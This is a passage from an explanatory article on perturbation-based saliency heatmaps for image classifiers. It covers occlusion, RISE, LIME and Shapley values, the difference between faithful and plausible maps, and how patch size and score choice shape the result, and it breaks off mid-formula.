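# Saliency heatmaps made by perturbing pixels: how they work, how faithful they are, and what they cost

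## What is a saliency heatmap?

A saliency heatmap shows which parts of an image mattered most when an image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, decided what the image depicts. The heatmap gives each pixel or region an importance value, and software draws these values as colours over the image. Red usually stands for high importance and blue for low, but this convention varies. One figure in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) includes some maps that show the evidence for a class in red and others that show it in blue.

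People make saliency heatmaps because a neural network gives an answer without reasons. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from them why it labelled one photograph "polar bear" and another "arctic fox". A heatmap is meant to show something narrower, which is where in a photograph the network found the information its answer depended on.

### From pixels to class scores

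A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour image has three numbers for each pixel (the amounts of red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255, so the 800 by 600 pixel image that Krishna (2026) uses as an example in a university lecture consists of 1,440,000 numbers. The classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last layer produces one score for each class on a fixed list. A forward pass is one run of the network on one image, from pixels to class scores. The network itself does not change during the run, so if someone alters the image and the scores change, the alteration caused the change.

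The numbers in the last layer are raw scores, which the literature calls logits. They can be of any size and can be negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one: it raises the constant e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the sum of them all. For a class c with raw score z_c, the probability is

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)),

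where K is the number of classes. Take a network with only three classes, and a photograph for which it computes raw scores of 4 for polar bear, 2 for arctic fox and 1 for snowplough. Softmax gives 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The probability for a class is its class score.

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Adding ten to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, a property that *Beyond Softmax* (2025) identifies as a source of distortion in some heatmaps. This dependence also affects how to read any map of probabilities. If the raw score for arctic fox rises from 2 to 4 while the score for polar bear stays the same, the polar bear's probability drops from 84% to 49%, even though the network has found no less evidence of a bear. For this reason, some methods track the raw score and others the probability, and their maps of the same photograph can differ.

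### One image, one class, one network

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, write a saliency map as S = Φ(f, x, c), where Φ is the method that makes the map, f is the trained network, x is the image and c is the class. Changing the network, image or class may change the map.

The class is the input that readers most easily forget. When Selvaraju and colleagues gave a network a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat and the map for "boxer" highlighted the dog. Unless someone asks for another class, software normally explains the one with the highest score, even if that class is wrong. A textbook chapter, *Saliency Maps*, has a photograph of an octopus on the sea floor that a well-known network labelled "eel" with a probability of 70%. A map of that decision explains the eel score, so it shows where the mistake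 came from, not how the network recognises an octopus.

A map also applies to only one photograph. To learn what a network does in general, a developer has to look at many maps or average them. Maps are appealing partly because they can differ between two networks that give the same label. In an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, 54 online workers compared explanations from two networks, one known to be more accurate overall, on images that both had classified correctly. Based only on the pictures, the workers rated the more accurate network as more reliable by an average of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to +2.

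The word "saliency" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. In vision research, a saliency map shows where people look first in a scene, and researchers check it with eye-tracking equipment. The literature on classifiers took the name from early computer vision, as *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) notes. A classifier's heatmap can look like a map of human gaze, but it describes a computation, and the two need not coincide. Selvaraju and colleagues compared heatmaps for a network that answers questions about pictures with records of where people had looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 question-image pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

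### Reading the network or changing the picture

There are two ways to make a map of a classifier's decision. The first needs access to the inside of the network, and most of its versions use gradients. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the raw score for a class would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass, which runs through the layers in reverse, computes this rate for all pixels at once, and the simplest gradient-based map displays the result. But where part of the network has reached its limit, a small change to the pixels doesn't change the score. The gradient is then zero, so the map shows no importance there even if removing the whole region would change the answer.

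Class activation maps also use the network's internals, but they stop at a deeper layer. A convolutional network scans an image with small learned filters, and the last of its scanning layers produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, the best-known method of this family, weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class's raw score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the photograph. The grid had only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, which is why Grad-CAM maps appear as soft blobs and seldom follow an object's outline.

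The other way leaves the inside of the network alone. Someone hides part of the photograph, runs a forward pass on the altered version, and records how far the score has fallen. Stefani and colleagues write the importance of a region U as

importance(U) = z_c(x) − z_c(x with U replaced),

with raw scores, and many methods do the same with probabilities. This is perturbation, and its oldest form slides a plain patch across the image. Because it needs only inputs and outputs, it is a black-box method: it works on a classifier that a company offers over the internet without revealing how it is built, and equally on types of network for which nobody has worked out a good gradient method. The price is one more forward pass for every region hidden, where a gradient-based map needs one forward and one backward pass in all.

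Another advantage of perturbation is that its result is easy to state, because each value on the map is the result of an experiment run on the classifier. To test how well Grad-CAM reflected the network, Selvaraju and colleagues used maps made by covering patches as the reference. This does not settle which maps are correct, since covering a patch also creates an image unlike any in the network's training data, but it does explain why perturbation maps are still valued alongside methods that need far less computation.

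### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs of animals in which every polar bear stands on snow and no other animal does. The classifier can distinguish the polar bears in these photographs by the snow alone. Given a new photograph of a bear on an ice field, it assigns "polar bear" a probability of 84%. Covering the bear lowers the probability only to 80%, but covering the snow lowers it to 30%. A heatmap that reflects what the classifier relied on should therefore highlight the snow more than the bear.

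*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind a prediction, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. The paper is about language software, but the definitions also apply to images. A map can have either quality without the other. The classifier's answer depended on the snow, so a faithful map marks the snow, even though people expect the bear to matter and would find a map of the bear more plausible. If the classifier had learned the shape of the bear, a single map could be both faithful and plausible.

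The example is invented, but the fault is common. A label applies to a whole photograph and doesn't indicate which pixels show the labeled object, so a classifier can learn to associate the class with whatever often appears in the background. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) lists snow that became associated with shovels. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a classifier confidently predicts "hummingbird" for pictures of a bird feeder with no bird in them. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a case in which water and waves alone often trigger the class "snorkel".

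The closest real case to the polar bear example is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, including one husky on snow that it had labeled a wolf and one wolf without snow that it had labeled a husky. Ten of the 27 people trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that marked the parts of the image that led to each prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

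Here the faithful explanation was useful because it was implausible. If the maps had marked the animals' faces, they would have looked better but done harm. *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns that explanations that look reasonable to a person may misrepresent the features the network used. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people should have no part in judging faithfulness, since anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject the idea that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people work better. They imagine a system that highlights sensible-looking words when the software's answer is right and punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the software reached its answers.

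This position is demanding but hard to avoid for heatmaps, because so many published comparisons measure agreement with people. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) openly defines plausibility as similarity to maps of human attention. Stefani and colleagues treat eye-tracking data as "ground truth", so they are measuring plausibility, even where they call it fidelity. Measures of agreement can also conflict, and for one recent type of network they found almost complete overlap with human gaze on one measure and almost no correlation on another. A third quantity, localisation, is how much of a map falls on the annotated object. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) distinguishes it from faithfulness, which it tests by hiding the regions that a map ranks highest or lowest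 and observing the prediction. For the polar bear classifier that relies on snow, a map with a higher localisation score would be less faithful, because it would highlight the bear instead of the snow.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. A heatmap inevitably loses information because it reduces a very long calculation to one value per region, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given task and kind of input.

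### Who wants the maps, and for what

Developers use heatmaps to find faults before a classifier goes into service. Accuracy figures often don't reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and contain the same shortcut. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares classifiers that rely on shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was responding to its questioner. One of its examples is a classifier that relied on a copyright tag in photographs of horses, an extreme case in which a single heatmap was enough to expose the problem.

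Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps to find a bias in a network and then reduced it. They trained the network to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other images from the search engine, but its accuracy was only 82% on their test set, and the heatmaps showed high importance on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

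A developer who already suspects that a network relies on a particular shortcut can measure how much of the heatmap's brightest area falls on it. An explainer by Google PAIR gives the example of a training set in which half of the cat photographs carry a watermark, and counts what share of the map's brightest pixels fall inside the watermark's rectangle. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) describes a similar test in which a small white square was added to the corner of training images. For the network trained on them, the map's peak fell in that corner on 96% of marked images with a plain gradient map and 100% with Grad-CAM. For a network trained without the square, it never did with either method. On clean images, the first network's peak still fell in the corner 56% of the time with the gradient map and 92% with Grad-CAM. Birchfield counts this in Grad-CAM's favour,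 because the network still relies on that corner. A user who didn't know that would see a bright patch over an empty corner and might well dismiss the map as faulty.

Doctors have a different use for the maps. A pathologist who examines a tissue slide with the help of a classifier wants to know whether it based "malignant" on the cells or on a fold in the tissue. *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, argues more generally that a doctor who bases a life-changing diagnosis on a network's prediction needs to trace it back to the decisive parts of the input. In practice, medical uses of heatmaps are often more modest. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026), a study of eye scans, presents Grad-CAM maps for eight scans, all from patients with the same disease because the test files were sorted by diagnosis. In the four scans that the network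 classified correctly, the bright regions lay on structures of the retina that "appeared relevant". The study offers the maps only as qualitative examples, which is fair, because a map that matches a doctor's expectations is plausible but may or may not be faithful. This is a particular problem for the pathologist, who is reassured by a map that marks the tumour because it agrees with the pathologist's own judgement.

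Engineers may want an explanation while a system is running. Software for deploying networks already includes tools for making heatmaps; OpenVINO, for example, has a toolkit that draws a map for each class on request. But a camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, and an operator deciding whether to stop a machine cannot use a map that arrives too late. A pathologist, by contrast, can wait a minute, and a developer can leave a computer running overnight.

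There is no correct answer against which these users can check a map. *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a photograph of a dog sitting behind a book, which a network labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient map marks the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the book. One of the methods may have failed, or the book may really have affected the score, and users can't tell which by looking at the two maps. Anyone who means to rely on a heatmap therefore needs to know whether it is right and whether it can be computed in time.

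## How does covering an image piece by piece produce a contour map?

The simplest perturbation method slides a plain square across the photograph, hiding one part at a time, and records the class score at each position. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced it, using a grey square, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether a network they had trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, located the object in a photograph or just used the surroundings, as the polar bear classifier used the snow.

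The literature calls this method occlusion. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the untouched photograph and record the score of the class to explain.
2. Cover the top left corner with a square patch.
3. Run the network on the altered photograph, subtract the new class score from the first one, and store the difference.
4. Put the original pixels back, move the patch by a fixed step and return to step 3, until the patch has crossed the whole photograph.

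In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) describe the patch as moving left to right and top to bottom. The order doesn't affect the map, because each run covers only one square of the original photograph.

The fall in score is the same subtraction as in the previous section. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it for a patch p as

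φ_p = f(x) − f(P_p(x)),

where f gives the class score and P_p(x) is the photograph x with the patch in place. Everything outside the patch stays visible, so the fall can be small if a second region carries the same evidence.

There is also a relative version. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, divide the fall by the starting score, which gives

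r_p = 1 − f(P_p(x)) / f(x).

Dividing the drop in score by the original score, f(x), gives 0.5 for a patch that halves the score, whether the score falls from 0.90 to 0.45 or from 0.10 to 0.05. Without the division, the values would be 0.45 and 0.05. Within one photograph, both methods give maps of the same shape because f(x) is the same for every patch. The choice matters when comparing photographs with different original scores.

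### Sixteen runs and two contour lines

Take an invented example. A photograph of a dog is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, and the network gives "dog" a score of 0.90. A grey patch of 56 by 56 pixels moves in steps of 56, so it fits four times across and four times down. That makes 16 positions and 16 runs, besides the first run on the untouched photograph. Two of the positions lie over the dog's head. With the patch on one of them the score is 0.20, and on the other it is 0.45, so the falls are 0.70 and 0.45. The falls at all 16 positions are:

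| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Row 2 | 0.01 | **0.70** | **0.45** | 0.02 |
| Row 3 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Row 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

The lines on a contour map connect points of equal importance, as those on a hiking map connect points of equal height. The simplest way to draw them is to give every pixel in a square the same value, which is the drop in the model's score when that square is covered. A line at 0.3 then encloses both head squares, a rectangle of 112 by 56 pixels, while a line at 0.6 encloses only the left one. The lines have right angles because the map has only 16 values, one for each square.

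To get smooth curves, software assigns each fall to the centre of its patch and fills in the pixels between centres by interpolation. An older version of MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, used linear interpolation by default, in which the value changes at a constant rate from one centre to the next. In the second row of the example, the centres are at pixels 28, 84, 140 and 196 from the left edge. Between the first two, the interpolated value rises from 0.01 to 0.70, passing 0.3 at about pixel 52 and 0.6 at about pixel 76. Further right, it drops below 0.6 at pixel 106 and below 0.3 at pixel 160.

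The inner line is therefore only about 30 pixels wide, and a reader might mistake it for the outline of the dog's muzzle. It looks more precise than the measurements behind it, because nobody ran the network with the patch centred at pixel 76 or 106, and no run hid anything smaller than a 56-pixel square.

### Overlapping patches

Halving the step to 28 pixels gives (224 − 56) / 28 + 1 = 7 positions in each direction, so the network runs 49 times. Sixteen of these runs repeat the old positions. One of the new positions is centred at pixel 112, halfway between the two positions over the head. Interpolation had estimated the fall there as 0.575, the mean of 0.70 and 0.45. Suppose the network now gives a score of 0.10 because the patch hides both of the dog's eyes. The measured fall is then 0.80, so the peak of the map moves to the middle of the head, and the right end of the 0.6 line moves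 from pixel 106 to pixel 128.

A smaller step replaces some estimates with measurements, although the lines between the 49 positions are still interpolated. The patch stays the same size. Halving the step again would take 169 runs, all with the same 56-pixel square.

Once patches overlap, there are two ways to turn the falls into a map. One is to plot each fall at the position of its patch, as in the example so far. The other is to give each pixel the average over all the patches that cover it:

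H_i = (1 / n_i) × (sum of φ_p over all patches p that cover pixel i),

where n_i is the number of those patches. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, average in this way, and so does Captum, a library of explanation methods for the PyTorch framework. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses the same recipe with a window of 5 by 5 pixels that moves one pixel at a time, so that the value of a pixel away from the edge is the average of 25 measurements.

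Averaging lowers the peaks. If four patches covering a pixel on the dog's head separately cut the score by 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30, the pixel's value is 0.55, so it falls outside the 0.6 contour even though one patch cut the score by 0.80. The same contour level therefore means different things on an averaged map and a map of patch positions.

Dividing by n_i matters because patches don't cover all pixels equally often. In the 49-run example, a pixel in the corner lies under one patch, a pixel at the middle of an edge under two and a pixel in the centre under four. Valois and colleagues' procedure adds up the values without dividing by this count, so with this grid the centre would look four times as important as the corners even if every patch caused the same fall.

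A step larger than the patch leaves strips of the image that no patch covers, and a step that does not divide the patch size evenly gives uneven coverage, according to the documentation of XAITK-Saliency's *SlidingWindow*, an open-source tool that generates the patches. Captum prevents gaps by requiring a step no larger than the patch, but its last patch may extend past the edge of the image. For example, when a 50-pixel patch moves 20 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image, its tenth position starts at pixel 180, where only 44 pixels are left to hide. Selvaraju and colleagues instead padded their photographs with zeros so that the map came out at full size.

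Overlap also makes a map less blocky. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies occlusion to recordings of brain activity using windows that overlap by half, and reports fewer abrupt jumps between neighbouring windows. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a chest X-ray classifier that scores each patch of the image separately, gets a similar effect by averaging maps from several shifted grids. The smoother map is easier to read, but part of its smoothness comes from the averaging, so the network's response may change more sharply than the map does.

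### The first three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus made two maps of this kind for each photograph. The first shows the probability of the correct class at each position of the grey square. It plots the score itself, whereas the example's map plots the fall in score, so here low values mark the important regions. The second shows the most probable label at each position. MONAI still returns both maps.

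The first of the three photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. In the first map, the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face. In the second, the most probable label remains "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it becomes "tennis ball" when the square hides the face and leaves the ball visible. Only the second map shows which label gained the lost probability.

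One of the other two photographs shows a car, and the other shows a dog among several people. To make a third kind of map, Zeiler and Fergus picked the feature map in the network's fifth layer that responded most strongly to the photograph, and recorded how its activity changed as the square moved. In the car photograph, this feature map responded to the text on the car, but the class score depended most on the wheel. In the dog photograph, it responded to the faces, while the class score depended on the dog. The strongest activity inside a network is therefore a poor guide to what its answer depends on. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the difference to the classifier using many feature maps.

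Zeiler and Fergus concluded that their network located objects and was "not just using broad scene context". Their three photographs can support this for three decisions, but they don't show how often the network relies on the background across 1,000 classes. Zintgraf and colleagues later found that AlexNet, the 2012 network from which Zeiler and Fergus had developed theirs, seemed to rely more on the sky in a photograph of a balloon than two newer networks did.

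### How patch size changes the map

Selvaraju and colleagues tried square patches 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide on their photograph of a cat and a dog, and preferred 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Zintgraf and colleagues preferred 10 for almost the same reason. In a square image 224 pixels wide, a 10-pixel patch hides 0.2% of the image, a 35-pixel patch 2.4% and a 90-pixel patch 16%. The two groups hid pixels in different ways, so their preferences don't necessarily conflict. Both groups chose by how the maps looked, which makes a map easier to read but doesn't show that it is more faithful.

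A patch that is too small may leave so much of the object visible that the score barely moves. Zintgraf and colleagues expected removing a single pixel to have no effect and were surprised to find a measurable one, but they could make little sense of which pixels in those maps counted for the class and which against. A patch that is too large hides several features at once, and the map cannot separate them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for tissue images, also warns that large patches may remove several features and that small ones can amplify noise and make the estimates unstable.

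Changing the patch size can change which parts of a photograph the map highlights, so a large-patch map is not just a blurred copy of a small-patch map. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that occlusion maps of one photograph concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. They attribute this to the network's nonlinearity, which means that the effect of hiding many pixels together is not the sum of the effects of hiding each alone. For instance, hiding either of a dog's eyes alone might lower the network's dog score by 0.02, while hiding both lowers it by 0.50. No calculation on the small-patch map could recover the 0.50. Each patch size measures the effect of a different change to the photograph, so there is no single correct map that better patch sizes would approach.

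Patch size also affects the size of the bright areas. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) shows occlusion maps of a photograph that a network labelled "matchstick" with a probability of 0.535. The area of positive evidence around the flame grows with the patch. Geometry makes some growth unavoidable. If the network depends on a spot 10 pixels wide, any 35-pixel patch touching it can lower the score, and the centres of those patches fill an area 44 pixels wide. With a 90-pixel patch, the area would be 99 pixels wide. A reader who doesn't know the patch size cannot tell a large important region from a small one mapped with a large patch.

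Sarpong and Commey argue that a heatmap is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it, and that authors should report those assumptions. For occlusion, they include the patch size, how far the patch moves at each step, what replaces the covered pixels, and the kind of score. Making the map with two or three patch sizes also helps, because a region that stands out at all of them is less likely to be a product of the chosen size.

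### When covering a region raises the score

One value in the invented example is negative because covering the third square of the bottom row raised the dog score from 0.90 to 0.93. A negative value means that the region counts against the class. For example, if a cat's tail lies in that square, the network gives some probability to "cat" while the tail is visible, and part of that probability shifts to "dog" when the patch hides the tail.

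Zintgraf and colleagues describe a photograph that a network correctly labelled "cockatoo". The bird's face supported the label, but parts of its body counted against it. The second most probable class was "white wolf", and they think the network most likely treated those parts of the body as evidence for a wolf. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly suggest that areas where covering raises a class's score may indicate other classes that the network confuses with it.

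The patch can also cause the rise, if its colour or texture resembles something typical of the class. And a rise of 0.03 may be too small to mean anything. The other class scores help to separate these cases, and they require no extra forward passes, because each pass produces scores for all classes. Competition between "dog" and "cat" is a reasonable explanation if "cat" loses probability at the same position where "dog" gains it, but has less support if no particular class loses much. MONAI keeps a separate map for every class, which makes the comparison easy.

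Later processing often removes this information. The study of brain recordings takes absolute values before combining the results, so a region that supports the class looks the same as one that counts against it. For one of its figures, *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* shifts the maps until no value is negative, so zero no longer means "no effect". Valois and colleagues derive their relative formula by assuming that covering never raises the score. When covering does raise the score, the formula gives a negative number (−0.03 for the cat's tail), but they interpret the finished map as a set of probabilities, which cannot be negative.

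### Maps of probabilities and maps of raw scores

As the arctic fox example showed, a probability can fall just because another class gains evidence. A map of raw scores excludes this competition. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two kinds of map for a photograph of elephants whose three most probable classes were all types of elephant. The raw-score maps looked alike, since the same features identify any elephant, but the probability maps differed and showed that the ears decided between the three classes.

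The softmax formula explains why. If covering a patch lowers the raw scores by small amounts, and d_k is the fall for class k, then the fall in the probability of class c is approximately

p_c × (sum over all other classes k of p_k × (d_c − d_k)).

Covering a patch changes the probabilities only through differences in how far each class's raw score falls. A patch that lowers the raw scores of all three elephant classes equally has almost no effect on how the network divides the probability among them. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a relation of the same form for Grad-CAM maps. It uses this relation to argue for mapping probabilities, since a map of raw scores can also highlight regions that belong to other classes, but it describes the choice as still under debate.

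*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the related point that, with gradient-based methods, two networks that give the same probabilities for all images close to a given one can still have very different raw-score maps. This is a reason to use probabilities if the aim is to explain the network's final answer.

When one class scores far above the rest, covering important evidence may barely change its probability. With raw scores of 14 for polar bear, 2 for arctic fox and 1 for snowplough, the probability of polar bear is above 99.99%. A patch that lowers only the polar bear score, from 14 to 8, removes a lot of evidence, but the probability is still 99.7%. The covered region would be nearly invisible on a probability map, though bright on a raw-score map.

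Zintgraf and colleagues partly avoid this by measuring a patch's importance as the fall in the base-2 logarithm of the class's odds, p / (1 − p), when the patch is covered. In the dog example, the drop in probability from 0.90 to 0.20 takes the odds from 9 to 0.25, which gives an importance of 5.2. A drop from 0.999 to 0.99 gives 3.3, though a plain probability map would show it as only 0.009. Log-odds depend only on the probability, so they still reflect competition between classes, but they also register changes near certainty.

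Users who don't make this choice get their software's default. MONAI converts the network's output to probabilities unless the user turns this off, whereas Xplique, another library of explanation methods, calculates the fall from raw scores.

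## What do random masks, superpixels and optimised masks add?

A sliding patch hides one region of one size at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears twice. For example, a network might give "dog" a score of 0.90 for a photograph of two dogs. If hiding either dog alone leaves the score at 0.90 and hiding both drops it to 0.10, a patch that never covers both dogs at once produces a blank occlusion map, even though the score depends on the dogs.

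The remedy is to hide several regions together, but there are too many combinations to try them all. A photograph divided into 16 squares has 65,536 possible combinations of hidden squares, and one divided into 49 has about 563 trillion. Later methods therefore try a random sample of combinations or search for a single, especially informative one.

### Averaging over random masks

RISE keeps about half of the photograph visible at a time, in random combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel λ as the average class score over all masks that leave it visible:

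S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ].

Here I is the image, M is a random mask, f gives the class score, and the symbol ⊙ means that each pixel is multiplied by its mask value. If a pixel matters to the class, the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible. In practice the method draws N masks and estimates the average as

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) × (sum over all N masks of f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ)),

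where E[M] is the average mask value, 0.5 if each cell has an even chance of being visible. The map is thus a stack of all the masks, each weighted by the score it produced.

A photograph with only four cells shows the arithmetic. A and B are the top cells, C and D the bottom ones, and each of four masks leaves two cells visible:

| Visible cells | Class score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.7 |
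| B and D | 0.2 |
| C and D | 0.1 |

Cell A is visible in the first two masks, so its value is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.50 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.15 for D.

These four masks are too few to give reliable values. D is visible exactly when A is hidden, so its low value could mean that D lowers the class score, or only that the score falls whenever A is hidden. Two more masks can separate these explanations. If the score is 0.75 with A and D visible, and 0.15 with B and C visible, the values become 0.75 for A, 0.38 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.35 for D. D moves from last place to third even though the network is the same.

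In the photograph of two dogs, where the patch failed, RISE makes both dogs stand out. If each dog is visible in half of the masks, independently of the other, the average score with the left dog visible is 0.90. The average for a piece of background, which has no influence, is 0.70, because three masks in four show at least one dog. The background value isn't zero because RISE records an average score, whereas occlusion records a fall in score. Only the differences between regions on a RISE map therefore carry information.

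For images of 224 by 224 pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask in three steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which turns the hard edges between cells into gradual transitions.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels, shifted at random by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

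Hiding each pixel independently, though simpler, would give 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks to sample from, and scattered single-pixel changes can distort a network's scores for reasons unrelated to the object. The random shift moves the borders between cells from mask to mask, so the finished map is not limited to a fixed grid of 49 squares.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment, using 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two widely used convolutional networks. Even then some of their maps were noisy, especially for photographs with objects of varying sizes. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that maps from grids with fewer than about six cells per side settle quickly but stay coarse. With more than 12 cells per side, the maps were noisy unless he used over 10,000 masks, and small cells rarely hide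 a whole feature at once. Users therefore still have to choose a grid size, much as they had to choose a patch size. Sakowicz also replaced the squares with irregular polygons, which modestly improved results on one kind of faithfulness test. On a test of whether the map's peak lay on the object, the polygons helped only when they were large.

As with occlusion, one set of runs gives a map for every class. Petsiuk and colleagues compared two of these maps for a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50 also detected a cow. The map for "sheep" marked the white sheep, and the map for "cow" marked a black one. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. This is plausible, but the map cannot confirm it.

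### Superpixels and a linear fit

RISE divides the photograph without regard to its content. LIME, the method behind the experiment with wolves and snow, hides superpixels instead, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced it for classifiers of any kind, with words taking the place of superpixels when the input is a text. For a photograph it works as follows:

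1. Divide the photograph into superpixels.
2. Grey out a random set of them, varying how many, and repeat this to get a collection of altered photographs.
3. Run the network on each altered photograph and record the class score.
4. Give each altered photograph a weight, which is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible.

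The linear model has the form

g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + … + w_n z_n,

where z_j is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit chooses the numbers w to minimise

sum over all altered photographs of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The map then colours each superpixel by its w_j, the amount that its presence adds to the predicted score. To keep the explanation short, the software first selects a fixed number of superpixels, ten in the paper's image example, and fits the model to those alone.

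In that example, the three most probable classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). The guitar was acoustic, but the superpixels with positive weights for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable.

The scores LIME gives the two dogs depend on σ, and neither the photograph nor the network determines which σ is right. Suppose each dog is one superpixel. With equal weights for all four combinations of visible and grey dogs, the best fit is g = 0.3 + 0.4 z_1 + 0.4 z_2, so each dog gets 0.4. With a very small σ, the fit depends almost entirely on the photographs in which at most one dog is grey. Those all score 0.90, so both dogs get roughly zero, and the map is as blank as the one from the sliding patch.

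Evidence from text, rather than images, suggests that testing combinations helps in practice. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words from any one review, so the researchers knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. A procedure that removed words one by one did much worse on decision trees, because changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

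The linear model is also LIME's main weakness. In the equal-weight fit for the two dogs, it is off by 0.2 on all four scores and predicts a "probability" of 1.1 for the untouched photograph. The paper acknowledges that there may be no faithful linear model where the network's behaviour is strongly nonlinear, and proposes measuring the fit's error on the altered photographs and showing it to the user. LIME also cannot show evidence that has no location. If a classifier labels all sepia photographs "retro", hiding superpixels cannot reveal the rule.

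Superpixels also make a map look more exact than it is. A separate algorithm, Quick-Shift by default, draws their borders along edges in the photograph, so a LIME map may trace a dog's outline closely even if the network responds only to a vague brown area. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compares several such algorithms on malaria images and reports that the resulting explanations differ. The description of a LIME map's method should therefore name the superpixel algorithm, just as the description for occlusion should give the patch size.

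### Dividing the score with Shapley values

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes a principled way to choose them, using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a group's joint earnings among its players. In an image, the players are the regions and the earnings are the class score.

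When the regions of a fully hidden photograph appear one at a time, each region's contribution is the change in the class score when it appears. This contribution depends on which regions are already visible, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. In the photograph of two dogs, whichever dog appears first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.90, and the second adds nothing. There are only two orders, so each dog gets (0.80 + 0) / 2 = 0.40.

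For n regions, the value of region i is

φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

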